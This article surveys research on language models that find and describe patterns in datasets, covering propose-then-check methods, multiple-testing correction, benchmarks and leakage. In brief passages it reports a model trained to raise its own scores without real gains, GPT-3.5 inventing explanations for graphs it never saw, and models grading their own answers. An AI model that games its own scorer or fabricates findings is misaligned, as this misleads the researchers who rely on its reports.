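# Using Language Models to Explain Datasets for Scientific Discovery

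## Dataset explanation and the 2024 proposal

Dataset explanation means using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to find a pattern in a dataset and state it in plain language. Suppose doctors have thousands of reports from patients describing how they felt on one of two drugs, and want to know how the two sets of reports differ. Reading them all would take weeks, and the doctors would probably look hardest for the side effects they already had in mind. A language model can read samples from both sets and suggest statements such as "patients on drug A more often mention feelings of paranoia", which someone can check against the remaining reports. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this task as its running example.

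Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) have since done something close to it with real drugs. *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities* used 410,198 Reddit posts that mentioned either of two drugs for diabetes and weight loss. OpenAI's GPT models picked out the posts in which people wrote about taking a drug themselves, and matched each complaint to a term in a standard medical dictionary. Among users who reported side effects and mentioned only one of the drugs, 39.4% reported nausea with semaglutide and 28.6% with tirzepatide. The groups had 17,937 and 7,125 people, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. But the two drugs may attract different patients, and the researchers had no demographic or clinical data to adjust for that, so they drew no formal conclusion about which drug causes more nausea. They also found complaints they describe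 as new for these drugs. Nearly 4% of users with side effects reported reproductive symptoms, mainly menstrual changes, which the researchers treat as a lead for proper trials to follow up.

In that study, the categories already existed, the models sorted the complaints into them, and people interpreted the counts. In full dataset explanation, the model also makes the first guess at the pattern.

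### What Singh and colleagues proposed

In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), Singh, Inala and colleagues at Microsoft Research named dataset explanation as a research priority. Their position paper bases its argument on a survey of existing methods. Interpretability, the study of how to make machine-learning models understandable to people, had by then come to mean a fairly narrow set of techniques, such as scoring how much each input word affects an output. Singh and colleagues defined interpretation more broadly, as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a language model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". They considered knowledge relevant if it is useful for a particular problem and audience.

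That definition covers explaining both models and datasets. An explanation of a model describes why it gave a certain answer or what goes on inside it, and is correct if it matches the model. Explaining a dataset means describing the patients, reviews or molecules that the data record, so the explanation must be accurate about them. A researcher may well fit a predictive model in the process, but only as a tool for explaining the dataset.

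The difference matters in practice because a model can contain patterns that the world does not. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested a language model that could only send queries to clinical prediction models and read their replies. The language model found deliberately planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs, so it described the models well. Yet only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships it reported held in later patients, twice the rate for randomly chosen pairs of variables. Most of these accurate descriptions of the models were therefore useless as claims about patients.

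Tools that write code or draw charts already speed up data analysis. In their 2024 paper, Singh and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that dataset explanation could help people discover things they did not know. They expected this to start modestly, with models proposing hypotheses for researchers to screen or test. They also suggested that, during and after that stage, natural-language explanations might help people understand otherwise opaque data, such as chemical compounds or DNA sequences.

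Dataset explanation seems a sensible place to start, because a source of hypotheses can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if checking is easy and the people who check are strict. *Data-driven discovery with large generative models* (2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, makes a similar case. It divides the problem into searching for hypotheses and verifying them, and recommends starting with existing datasets partly because verification there needs no new data collection. Easy verification also carries a risk. The position paper behind the proposal, by Majumder, Surana and colleagues and of the same title, warns of an "explosion of false discoveries via p-hacking", which means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. The supply of hypotheses has also grown faster than the means of checking them, and *The Need for Verification* (2025) describes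 an overwhelming influx of unverified ones.

### Tables and text

How a model explains a dataset depends on whether the data are in a table or are text. With a table, the model can write code that computes statistics and draws charts, much as an analyst would. Perhaps the most popular example in 2024 was ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which runs the model's code on a file the user uploads.

The alternative is to fit a simpler predictive model to the table and have the language model describe that. A generalised additive model suits this well because it predicts an outcome by adding up one curve per variable, so a reader can see the effect of age, for example, on a single graph. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) showed that GPT-4 can describe such a model one graph at a time. Singh and colleagues note that language models spot surprising features in these curves largely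 because of their prior knowledge of the field. That knowledge also makes it hard to tell whether a pattern the language model reports came from the table or from its training.

Language models now explain datasets mainly through code and charts. In a data-analysis agent, a language model writes and runs analysis code in a loop and decides the next step itself. According to the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), these agents explain data mostly through exploratory analysis and visualisation, and do little to interpret fitted models.

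Simple models that do well on tables have struggled with text, because most words are missing from most documents and what a word contributes depends on its neighbours. One solution is to use a language model to help build a linear model or a decision tree, so that a researcher can still see which words and phrases predict the outcome. A looser approach links several prompts together. The language model might produce a tree of explanations that applies to every document in the dataset and shows its hierarchy of themes, or a chain in which a later prompt checks an earlier answer. A language model can also describe the pattern directly in a sentence. *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) did this by searching for the instruction that best lets a language model predict the data.

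Singh and colleagues order these options along a trade-off in which low-level explanations are more faithful to the data but leave people more work. In the two-drug case, a chart of how often each symptom occurs stays close to the reports, but a doctor may have to study hundreds of bars to learn anything from it. A decision tree is shorter and leaves more out. The sentence "Patients on drug A more often mention paranoia" takes a second to read, but it could be exaggerated or invented, and a reader couldn't tell from the sentence alone.

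The paper puts hallucination, meaning incorrect or baseless explanations, first among the obstacles. It also warns that small changes in a prompt's wording can completely change the substance of the answer, and that models may ignore material in the middle of a long input. Both problems are especially harmful in dataset explanation, because two analysts who phrase the same question differently may get different patterns from the same reports, and the model may never mention a side effect that appears only halfway through them. Asking the model to grade its own explanation is a weak safeguard, since it may rate the explanation too highly.

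### Propose, then check

Most methods therefore separate proposing hypotheses from testing them. In the two-drug example, the researcher first sets aside part of the reports, often half, as held-out data, which neither the researcher nor any model may consult while forming hypotheses. A language model, called the proposer, then reads a sample of the remaining reports for each drug, ideally with a note on what the researcher wants to know, and lists some hypotheses. Thousands of reports may not fit into one prompt, so the researcher repeats this step with new samples until the list is long enough.

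Each hypothesis takes the form of a predicate, a description that is true or false of a single text, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". This form makes checking possible, because one can count the texts that fit. A validator, which is a second model or some other procedure, goes through many reports and decides for each whether the predicate is true. The score of a hypothesis *h* is then a difference between two shares, which Zhong and colleagues call its validity:

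V(*h*) = share of drug A reports for which *h* is true − share of drug B reports for which *h* is true

If 9% of the reports on drug A mention paranoia and 4% of those on drug B do, V is 0.05. The researcher keeps hypotheses whose V is clearly positive and discards those whose V is near zero. A hypothesis that passes a stated check like this becomes a finding.

The separation makes hallucination much less harmful, since a baseless hypothesis should fail the count. But this protection is only as reliable as the validator, which is usually a language model too. Labelling errors that affect both sets of reports equally mostly make a real difference harder to see. If errors are more common in one set, perhaps because the patients on one drug write in a more anxious style, they can create a false difference that more data of the same kind will not remove.

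Held-out data also help to filter out chance patterns. A proposer that has read thirty reports will describe some patterns that occur in them only by chance, and a check on the same thirty would confirm those patterns. They have no reason to recur in new reports, but the new reports must stay unused until the check. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, points out that code written by a language model may load the held-out file by mistake during the exploratory stage, and that no statistical correction can then repair the result. Sargsyan's remedy is to run that code in an environment where the file does not exist.

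### How many findings chance alone produces

Some chance differences still get through, because two random samples almost always differ a little. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Many fields call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People so often misread the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true or false that the American Statistical Association issued a statement about it in 2016, as *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* recounts.

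A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one hypothesis, but a language model can write hundreds. Suppose a researcher randomly splits a set of reports into two groups, so there is no systematic difference to find, and then tests 500 hypotheses about how the groups differ. About 25 of them (500 × 0.05) will be significant at the 5% level. All of these will be spurious, but each will be written in fluent English, and a reader can easily think of a plausible explanation for it.

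Multiple-testing correction makes the threshold stricter to allow for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 500 hypotheses needs a p-value below 0.0001. This keeps the probability of any false finding to at most 5%, but real, modest differences also fail the stricter test. *MultipleTesting.com* (Menyhart, Weltz and Győrffy, 2021) describes Bonferroni as the most stringent method and says it tends to miss real effects when there are many tests.

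The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all those reported. The researcher picks a tolerable rate, say 10%, and sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the *k*th smallest is (*k*/500) × 0.10, which is 0.0002 for the first p-value, 0.0004 for the second and 0.01 for the fiftieth. The researcher finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and accepts its hypothesis and all those earlier in the list.

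If 40 of the 500 hypotheses were instead true and showed up strongly in the data, uncorrected testing would report those 40 and about 23 false positives, while Benjamini-Hochberg would report the same 40 with only about 4 false positives. On the shuffled heaps, if the tests are independent, Benjamini-Hochberg reports nothing at least nine times in ten.

Held-out data allow a less strict correction. The researcher can run all 500 tests on the exploratory half of the shuffled reports, then use the held-out half to retest only the 25 or so that pass, correcting for 25 tests instead of 500. This raises the Bonferroni threshold to 0.002, which makes a real effect far easier to detect, and the probability that any of the 25 false positives passes again is still at most 5%.

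Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, which is a problem when an agent invents each hypothesis after seeing the last result. Online methods start with an allowance for error, and each test uses up some of it while each discovery restores some. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses one of these methods. In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, a different online method kept the false discovery rate near 1%, whereas testing every hypothesis at the 5% level gave 41%.

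Those figures come from simulated tests, but language models do about as badly in practice. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had models propose patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, a task with the same structure. Without correction, the false discovery rates ran from 40% to 95%. The researchers then tested the proposals on fresh outputs, using a relative of Benjamini-Hochberg that remains valid when hypotheses overlap, as "mentions rude staff" and "mentions unhelpful staff" do. This lowered the rate to about 10%, their target, but with the same number of queries it also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average.

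These calculations would not settle what explains the gap between the nausea figures for semaglutide and tirzepatide. The gap would remain after any such correction, but it may reflect differences between the people who take each drug.

### Four ways to test an explanation

Singh and colleagues argue that the ideal test of any interpretation is whether using it improves an outcome people care about in a real setting, and that ratings of how good an explanation looks are of little use by themselves. Work on dataset explanation has mostly relied on other tests. Researchers plant a pattern in the data, or choose one that is already known, and see whether the model recovers it. This gives a clear score, but if the pattern was already known, the model may have seen it in training and merely be recalling it, a problem called leakage. When nobody knows the answer, researchers check the model's statements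 on held-out data or show them to experts, who can also judge whether a true statement is new or worth knowing. A new experiment is a stricter test, because the researcher changes the supposed cause and observes whether the effect follows. Some researchers also audit the process itself to learn how often it turns chance, selective analysis or labelling errors into confident claims.

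## Tests in which the right answer is known

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) ran an early known-answer test on 54 collections of texts. Earlier researchers had sorted the texts in each collection into two groups by topic, stance, grammaticality or some other property. Each collection came with at least one human description of what set the first group apart, such as "is about sports". These descriptions were hidden from the system and served as the answer key.

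Their system was an early form of the propose-then-check method. The proposer, OpenAI's GPT-3, read five texts from each group at a time and wrote 60 candidate descriptions from many such samples. For each candidate, the validator then compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group, and judged which text fitted the description better. The system returned the five candidates that best distinguished the groups. Without knowing which version of the system had written them, the researchers compared these five with the answer key and counted only the best one.

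A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) came close to the human description in only 4 of the 54 tasks (7%) when it worked alone. Adding the validator raised this to 17 tasks. Training the proposer further, or fine-tuning it, on 302 example hypotheses raised it to 33 (61%), and the 175-billion-parameter version reached 41 (76%). These counts include near misses, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports". If only descriptions with mostly the same meaning count, the best system got 31 of 54. A scientist without an answer key would also have to decide which of the five descriptions to believe.

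### A correct explanation should work as an instruction

The iPrompt algorithm, from the same year, starts from a different idea. If a sentence really explains the data, a language model that reads the sentence first should predict the data better. Suppose each row of a dataset pairs an input with an output, and in one row "2 5" gives "7". After the sentence "Add the inputs", a capable model will assign "7" a high probability. iPrompt therefore looks for the readable string *s* with the highest score:

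score(*s*) = Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *s*, *xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the input in row *i*, *yᵢ* is the correct output, and P is the probability the model gives that output after reading *s* and *xᵢ*. Summing over all rows helps rule out explanations that fit only some of them by chance. For example, "Add two to the larger number" also turns 2 and 5 into 7, but it turns 3 and 1 into 5, when the correct output is 4.

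There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so iPrompt searches for a good one. It first shows the model some rows of data followed by the unfinished sentence "To compute the output from the input," and has the model complete it in several ways. On the addition data, the model might write "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output". iPrompt scores these candidates on the data and keeps the best, say "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order". It then cuts each one off at a random point, leaving "Combine the" and "Sum", and has the model write new endings, which might give "Combine both arguments", "Sum the numbers" and "Sum all inputs". iPrompt scores these too and repeats the cycle until the scores stop improving, perhaps at "Sum the numbers".

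To see how much each step mattered, Singh and colleagues used mean reciprocal rank. A task's score is one divided by the position of the first correct explanation in the ranked list, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5, and they averaged these scores over the tasks. On arithmetic, iPrompt scored 0.557 with repeated cycles and 0.075 without them. Hiding the example rows during proposal lowered the score only to 0.400, presumably because there are few simple operations to guess and the scoring step could pick out the right one. On language tasks, such as naming a country's capital, hiding the rows lowered the score from 0.278 to 0.015.

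The researchers also compared iPrompt with AutoPrompt, an older method that optimizes the same score by swapping individual words. iPrompt's top explanation was correct on 60% of the arithmetic tasks, compared with 13% for AutoPrompt. iPrompt also did better on two sets of language tasks, by 37% to 7% on one and 28% to 8% on the other. AutoPrompt's strings are mostly gibberish. For example, one string for addition contained "Returns Adding togetherFont accomplish".

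An explanation counted as correct if it contained a keyword, which is a generous standard. For addition the keywords were "add", "sum" and "+", so iPrompt got credit for "Create a function named 'sum". But four PhD students who rated the explanations also clearly preferred iPrompt's, so its advantage doesn't depend on the keywords.

A more basic limit is that iPrompt cannot find a rule its model cannot carry out. These tests used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Even when the researchers gave it the true instruction, it got only 54% of the arithmetic outputs right, and 9% in one set of language tasks. If the model fails with the right explanation, that explanation scores no better than a wrong one. He and Chen (2025) note in *From Reasoning to Learning* that this problem applies to hypothesis testing in general, since a model that applies rules unreliably may keep bad hypotheses and throw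 out good ones. Today's models can follow far more instructions than GPT-J could, so the limit is less severe for simple tasks, but it probably still applies to patterns in unfamiliar kinds of data.

Singh and colleagues also tried iPrompt on chemistry, using Galactica, a model trained on scientific text. The Tox21 dataset records which compounds are toxic to each of 12 biological targets. The researchers gave iPrompt the names of compounds, labelled "Yes" if toxic and "No" if not, and it had to explain the labels. They counted any explanation containing "tox" as correct, and iPrompt's mean reciprocal rank was 0.83. A null baseline with blank inputs and outputs, which shows what the model writes without data, scored 0, so the mention of toxicity did come from the examples. But "toxic" is only the name of the label, and a chemist wouldn't learn from it what makes these molecules toxic. Galactica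 may also have just recognised the names of known poisons.

The protein test removed that shortcut by giving the model raw amino-acid sequences instead of names. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.20 for distinguishing cytoplasmic proteins from membrane proteins, and 0.08 for distinguishing proteins that bind RNA from those that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The second score is barely above the 0.03 of the null baseline, which uses no data.

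### Reading the curves of a fitted model

For tables, a known-answer test can be as simple as asking what a graph shows. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) fitted a generalised additive model to records of pneumonia patients from 78 US hospitals. They converted each of the model's curves into a text list of intervals, giving the effect on the predicted risk of death and a margin of error for each interval. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, so GPT-4 summarised one curve at a time and then combined the summaries.

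*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (February 2024), by much the same team, measured how well this works on curves from several datasets. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. GPT-3.5 got 3, 2 and 9 right on the same three tests. GPT-4 also wrongly classified 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, though most of those 9 nearly were.

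Flagging odd curves is closer to discovery. GPT-4 flagged a drop in the predicted risk of death at very high levels of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It suggested that there were too few such patients for a reliable estimate, or that doctors treated them more aggressively. A clinician rated the response as accurate and potentially useful. GPT-4 also flagged physically impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein. But it listed as a surprise that risk falls as blood pressure rises, although very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients. There was no answer key for surprises, so we cannot tell from these examples how many GPT-4 missed or how many of its warnings were worth following up.

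### Redoing published analyses

*DiscoveryBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, tests the whole process of getting from a raw table to a conclusion. It contains 264 tasks in six fields, including sociology, biology and economics, based on reproduced analyses from more than 20 published papers. Each task hides either the context of a finding, its variables or the relationship between them. For example, one paper found that socioeconomic status affects whether people complete a college degree more strongly for women than for men. The task gives an agent the dataset and asks how the effect compares between the sexes. Agents did worse on tasks that hide the variables or the context, which require a wider search.

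A language model grades the answer, since two people rarely word a finding the same way. The score is the product of three values: the match in context, the match in variables and the accuracy of the relationship. If the finding has several parts, the last two are averaged across them. For example, an answer would score 40 out of 100 if it had the right context, an 80% match in variables, and a relationship that was true but too vague, which earns half marks.

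In July 2024 the best unaided agent scored 16.3%. The paper's headline figure of 25% comes from an agent that was told its score against the answer key after each attempt and could try up to three times. The best unaided agent scored 55% on tasks that needed only correlations and zero on those that needed spatial statistics or ecological models.

Scores have since risen, though probably by less than the models have improved. In *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of research tests that includes DiscoveryBench, the best score was 33.7, according to *Agentics 2.0* (2026). In July 2026, *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) reported 13.2 for GPT-4o and 26.9 for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. Scores from different judges are also hard to compare. The judge in *GenoMAS* (2025), a study of agents for genetic data, gave the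 official answer a score of only 85 when comparing that answer with itself.

### Planting rules in text

DiscoveryBench gives the agent named columns, but a method that works from text must first work out what to measure. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 194 datasets, most of them synthetic. (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues had already planted patterns in part of their 2023 benchmark.) For a synthetic dataset, the researchers choose some features, such as opposing corporate tax cuts or supporting social justice, and a rule that turns them into an outcome, such as a vote. A language model then writes texts that express the features. The method under test receives only the texts and outcomes.

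This lets the researchers adjust the difficulty. They can add features, make the rule depend on combinations of them, flip some outcomes at random, include irrelevant details, or express the features less directly. The main measure, the hypothesis discovery rate, is the share of true features found multiplied by how accurately the method describes their effects. If a method finds three of four features and its descriptions average 0.8 for accuracy, the rate is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The rate does not penalize false hypotheses, which is a serious omission in a test of discovery. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it measures only recall, and on their real datasets they instead check how well hypotheses predict new cases.

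Most of the synthetic results come from HypoGeniC, a method that keeps a list of hypotheses, scores them by their predictions and adds new ones when the old ones fail. With one feature and no noise, the best model recovered 93.8% of the planted rules. Rules that combined two features were no harder overall, but with deeper combinations the best model recovered only 38.8%. The model that did best on the easy tasks fell to about 40% at the highest level of noise, and also at the highest level of irrelevant detail. Here too, a language model judged whether the hypotheses matched the planted rules. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of decisions about whether a feature matched, so its errors can't explain drops of this size.

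These results are already old, since the February 2026 revision of the paper covers GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, all released between July 2024 and January 2025. A better guide to current models is *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark from November 2026 with 80 artificial "worlds" in 20 domains, where agents must find the answer without being told what form it takes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. When the two leaders tried again, the outcome was the same on only 78% of the worlds. Still, the best models can now often recover planted patterns.

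*Searching for What Matters* (October 2026) sets a task closer to open-ended research, in which each dataset contains several hypotheses. It also grades them more strictly. The evaluator uses 60,000 samples of what happens after an intervention on the data, and allows a 10% error in the size of an effect.

### When the model may already know the answer

Leakage is a particular danger when the known answer is a published finding. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) set out the assumptions economists need when they use these models to make predictions from text. The central one is "no training leakage". A test score is misleading if the test texts are more likely than the other texts of interest to have been in the training data, and the model does better on texts it was trained on. The paper compares this to omitted-variable bias, in which a factor left out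 of the analysis produces an apparent effect. It argues that the same condition applies when a model generates hypotheses. For example, economists have long used the distance people live from a college to estimate how education affects earnings, so a model that suggests this idea today is probably repeating it from its training data.

Ludwig and colleagues demonstrated this problem by giving GPT-4o the first half of descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330. The same instruction increased its exact completions of financial headlines from 60 to 73. They also cite a study in which Llama 2 was asked to predict companies' risks from their autumn 2019 calls with investors, and mentioned Covid-19 in over a quarter of cases.

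Their safest remedy is to take a model whose weights are fixed and public and test it on documents that appeared later. Confidential records can also work. A random sample from a known archive satisfies their condition too, since it contains memorised texts in the same proportion as the archive. But this condition is too weak for a test of discovery, because a model that had memorised the entire archive would still pass.

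Using private data may not rule out prior knowledge if papers about the data are public. The pneumonia records had never been released, but several papers had discussed models fitted to them. When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for surprises in such a model without showing it the model, it invented five and explained each. GPT-4 instead replied that it couldn't see any graphs.

DiscoveryBench also has a null baseline, in which the model sees the question and a description of the dataset but no data. Llama-3 scored 11.5 this way, against 11.5 to 13.5 for ordinary agents that used Llama-3 with the data, so the analysis contributed little to its answers. GPT-4o scored zero because it refused to guess, so its score doesn't show what it remembered. GenoMAS's no-analysis baseline revealed a different flaw. On 9 of 20 biology tasks, a model could score about 70 by repeating information given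 in the question, but it scored about 1.5 on the other 11.

Synthetic data prevent a model from relying on memorised findings, but it may still guess a planted rule because the rule is plausible. In HypoBench, models that saw only a description of the task recovered over half of the simplest rules for college admissions and shoe sales. Liu and colleagues therefore also reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F in maths were admitted. Three of the four models could still find simple reversed rules from the data, but the average discovery rate on complex ones was below 15%. Results were more encouraging in a similar test on curves, where researchers swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male improved the chance of survival in the altered model, and remarked that this was counterintuitive. Such reversals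 seem the best check on recall, since the language model's prior knowledge points to the wrong answer.

### Patterns that are not in the answer key

These tests cannot show that a method can find something nobody knew. They may even count a good discovery as a mistake because it differs from the answer key. For example, many researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Zhong and colleagues' system instead described the two groups as movie reviews and plot summaries. The dataset's creators had built it that way, but several recent papers had overlooked this. If the answer in the key had been "subjective", the system's better description would have been marked wrong.

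Planted patterns also tend to be ones that people already know how to look for. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the language model and a script written for the purpose both found nearly all the planted flaws. The unexpected relationships the language model proposed held up in later patients less often than the strongest candidates from an ordinary regression scan.

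## Findings from real data, checked on held-out data or by experts

For most real datasets, the correct explanation isn't known, so researchers check hypotheses on held-out data or ask people to judge them. Zhong and colleagues (2023) did both. Their task, D5, gives a system two collections of texts, or corpora, and a goal stated in words, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. The system must return predicates that are relevant to the goal and true more often of texts in one corpus than in the other.

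### Two corpora and a stated goal

The goal matters because two corpora usually differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to what the researcher wants to know. Zhong and colleagues built 300 synthetic problems to test this. In one kind of problem, every text in corpus A is in English and every text in corpus B is in French, while 60% to 100% of A is about sports and the same share of B is about art. If the goal is to compare topics, "is about sports" is correct and "is in English" is wrong, even though the language difference is more obvious.

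With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system was right 27% of the time when it had both the goal and a validator. Without the goal it was right 15% of the time. Without the validator it had to pick one of its hypotheses at random, and was right 8% of the time. Under looser grading that also counts answers similar to the correct one, the 27% rises to 53%. On a version built from New York Times articles, the full system scored 55%.

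For real data, the researchers gave GPT-3 small samples of the texts most typical of each corpus, and it generated 60 hypotheses. Flan-T5, a smaller model they had trained on 3,138 ratings by crowd workers, then estimated the validity V(*h*) of each hypothesis, the difference between the shares of texts in the two corpora that fit the hypothesis. The system kept hypotheses with a p-value below 0.001. However, Flan-T5 used the same half of the data that GPT-3's samples came from. The researchers held out the other half for human evaluation. Three crowd workers rated how certain they were that a hypothesis fitted a text, and the average rating replaced a yes-or-no judgment.

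The system produced 3,296 discoveries on 675 real problems. Human checking was expensive, so the researchers checked only 21 discoveries, at a cost of about $1,500. They picked ones that were relevant, needed no expert knowledge to judge, and seemed likely to reach significance with fewer than 200 texts. Thirteen remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This result can't be used to estimate the success rate for the whole set, because the researchers chose the 21 partly for their good chance of passing.

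Some of the 13 findings might be interesting. For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself, and women mention children or family more often than men when describing happy moments. Others are true but useless, such as the finding that headlines from 2020 discuss the coronavirus more than headlines from 2019.

The validator's scores also overstated differences between corpora, relative to human ratings. For legroom, the difference was 0.38 by the validator's scores and 0.16 by the crowd workers' ratings. The validator's figure was higher for all 13 discoveries, averaging 0.29 against 0.12. Small samples can't explain the legroom gap, since the p-value reported for the human figure implies a margin of error of roughly 0.10 either way. Part of the gap may come from the workers' ratings, because any text they found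 confusing counted as half true, which shrinks the measured difference between the two corpora. The validator's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ones, so they are somewhat useful for choosing which hypotheses to examine first, but they aren't reliable estimates of effect size.

A side experiment suggests that optimising for such a score makes the problem worse. Zhong and colleagues trained Flan-T5 to write hypotheses that Flan-T5 itself scored highly. The average score Flan-T5 gave rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the score human raters gave rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

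The researchers themselves judged relevance and novelty. They rated 79% of GPT-3's hypotheses as directly relevant when it was given the goal and 52% when it wasn't. But they were computer scientists and acknowledge that they had no research expertise in most of the fields their data came from. Crowd workers have the same limitation, since only a lawyer can reliably tell, for example, whether a contract grants an irrevocable licence.

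### Finding the features before naming them

A language model that proposes hypotheses from a few dozen texts at a time can easily miss a pattern that shows up only across thousands. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a language model only after ordinary statistics have found the pattern. Its method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts in a text that predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline.

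It starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers (here 1,536 per text) that represent a text's meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to represent each embedding with a few active features out of roughly a thousand, and to reconstruct the embedding from them. Because a single text touches on few concepts, limiting the number of active features tends to produce features that each match one recognisable concept. Training does not use the outcome.

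Next, a regression selects the features that predict the outcome. For a numerical outcome *y* and feature values *z*, it chooses the weights *β* that minimise

(1/*N*) Σ (*yᵢ* − Σ *βⱼzᵢⱼ*)² + *λ* Σ |*βⱼ*|

The first term is the average squared error over the *N* texts. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds to the total for every non-zero weight, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjust *λ* until the desired number of features remains, usually 20. GPT-4o then reads ten texts in which a feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and describes how the two groups differ. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature.

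Movva and colleagues tried this on news headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, with 20 hypotheses for each. They tested each dataset's 20 hypotheses together in a regression on held-out texts, and 45 of the 60 were significant after a Bonferroni correction. Three competing methods produced 24, 23 and 20 significant hypotheses. The method with 20 was HypoGeniC, which produced most of the synthetic results in HypoBench.

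The count favours distinct hypotheses, but some repetition remains. Six of the 15 significant findings about restaurant reviews are complaints about staff or service. HypoGeniC also predicted the restaurant ratings slightly better, though partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating.

The headlines came from Upworthy, a site that had randomly shown its readers different headlines for the same article. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question or described something good for a community got fewer. Because the assignment was random, the headline must have caused any real difference in clicks. But surprise may not have been the cause, since two headlines for one article usually differ in several ways.

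In Congress, Democratic speeches were more likely to criticize tax breaks for the wealthy, and Republican speeches were more likely to discuss illegal immigration. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". That probably reflects Republican control of the chambers in 2005–07 and has little to do with the party's beliefs.

Some of these patterns were new even though researchers had studied both datasets closely. An earlier study of Congress had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Those phrases alone gave an AUC of 0.61, meaning that they ranked a random Republican speech as more Republican than a random Democratic one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding 33 findings from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74. The findings are also easier to read than the phrases. The old list linked "oil companies" to Democrats, while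 the new findings show that Democrats were criticising those companies.

Analyzing the speeches from Congress with this method cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes. HypoGeniC cost $11 and took almost ten hours on less than a fifth of the speeches, because it uses a language model to check hypotheses against every training text.

### What the theorem guarantees

A feature may predict clicks very well and still get a bad name. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a feature or concept. Then

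S(concept) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the shares of texts without the concept and without the feature)

Precision here is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. If the name matches the feature perfectly, δ is zero and the concept predicts as well as the feature does.

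Suppose a feature has an S of 0.16 for clicks, and GPT-4o names it "mentions surprise". Precision and recall are both 0.8, and the feature and the concept each occur in 5% of headlines. Then δ is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, and the theorem guarantees only that S for the concept is at least −0.05, so it could be zero. Of the 15 significant effects that Movva and colleagues found for headlines, 14 are smaller than 0.21. The theorem explains why the method can work, but evidence that it worked for effects of this size has to come from the held-out texts.

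A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the held-out texts, and holding texts out does not correct for its biases. For example, it might be more likely to apply the label "criticizes government policies" to a speech if it can identify the speaker as a Democrat from other parts of the speech. The D5 results are a reason to have people label at least a sample of the texts.

### Known and unknown concepts

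Sparse autoencoders had a poor reputation by the time this method appeared. Large evaluations in 2025 found that they did worse than simple alternatives at detecting a given concept in a text and at steering a model towards one, and a team at Google DeepMind made research on them a lower priority. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), written by the developers of HypotheSAEs, argues that these results concern tasks where the concept is already known, such as detecting sarcasm or steering a model towards it. Someone who wants to know why readers click on a headline doesn't have a concept yet, and needs a long list of candidates to choose from.

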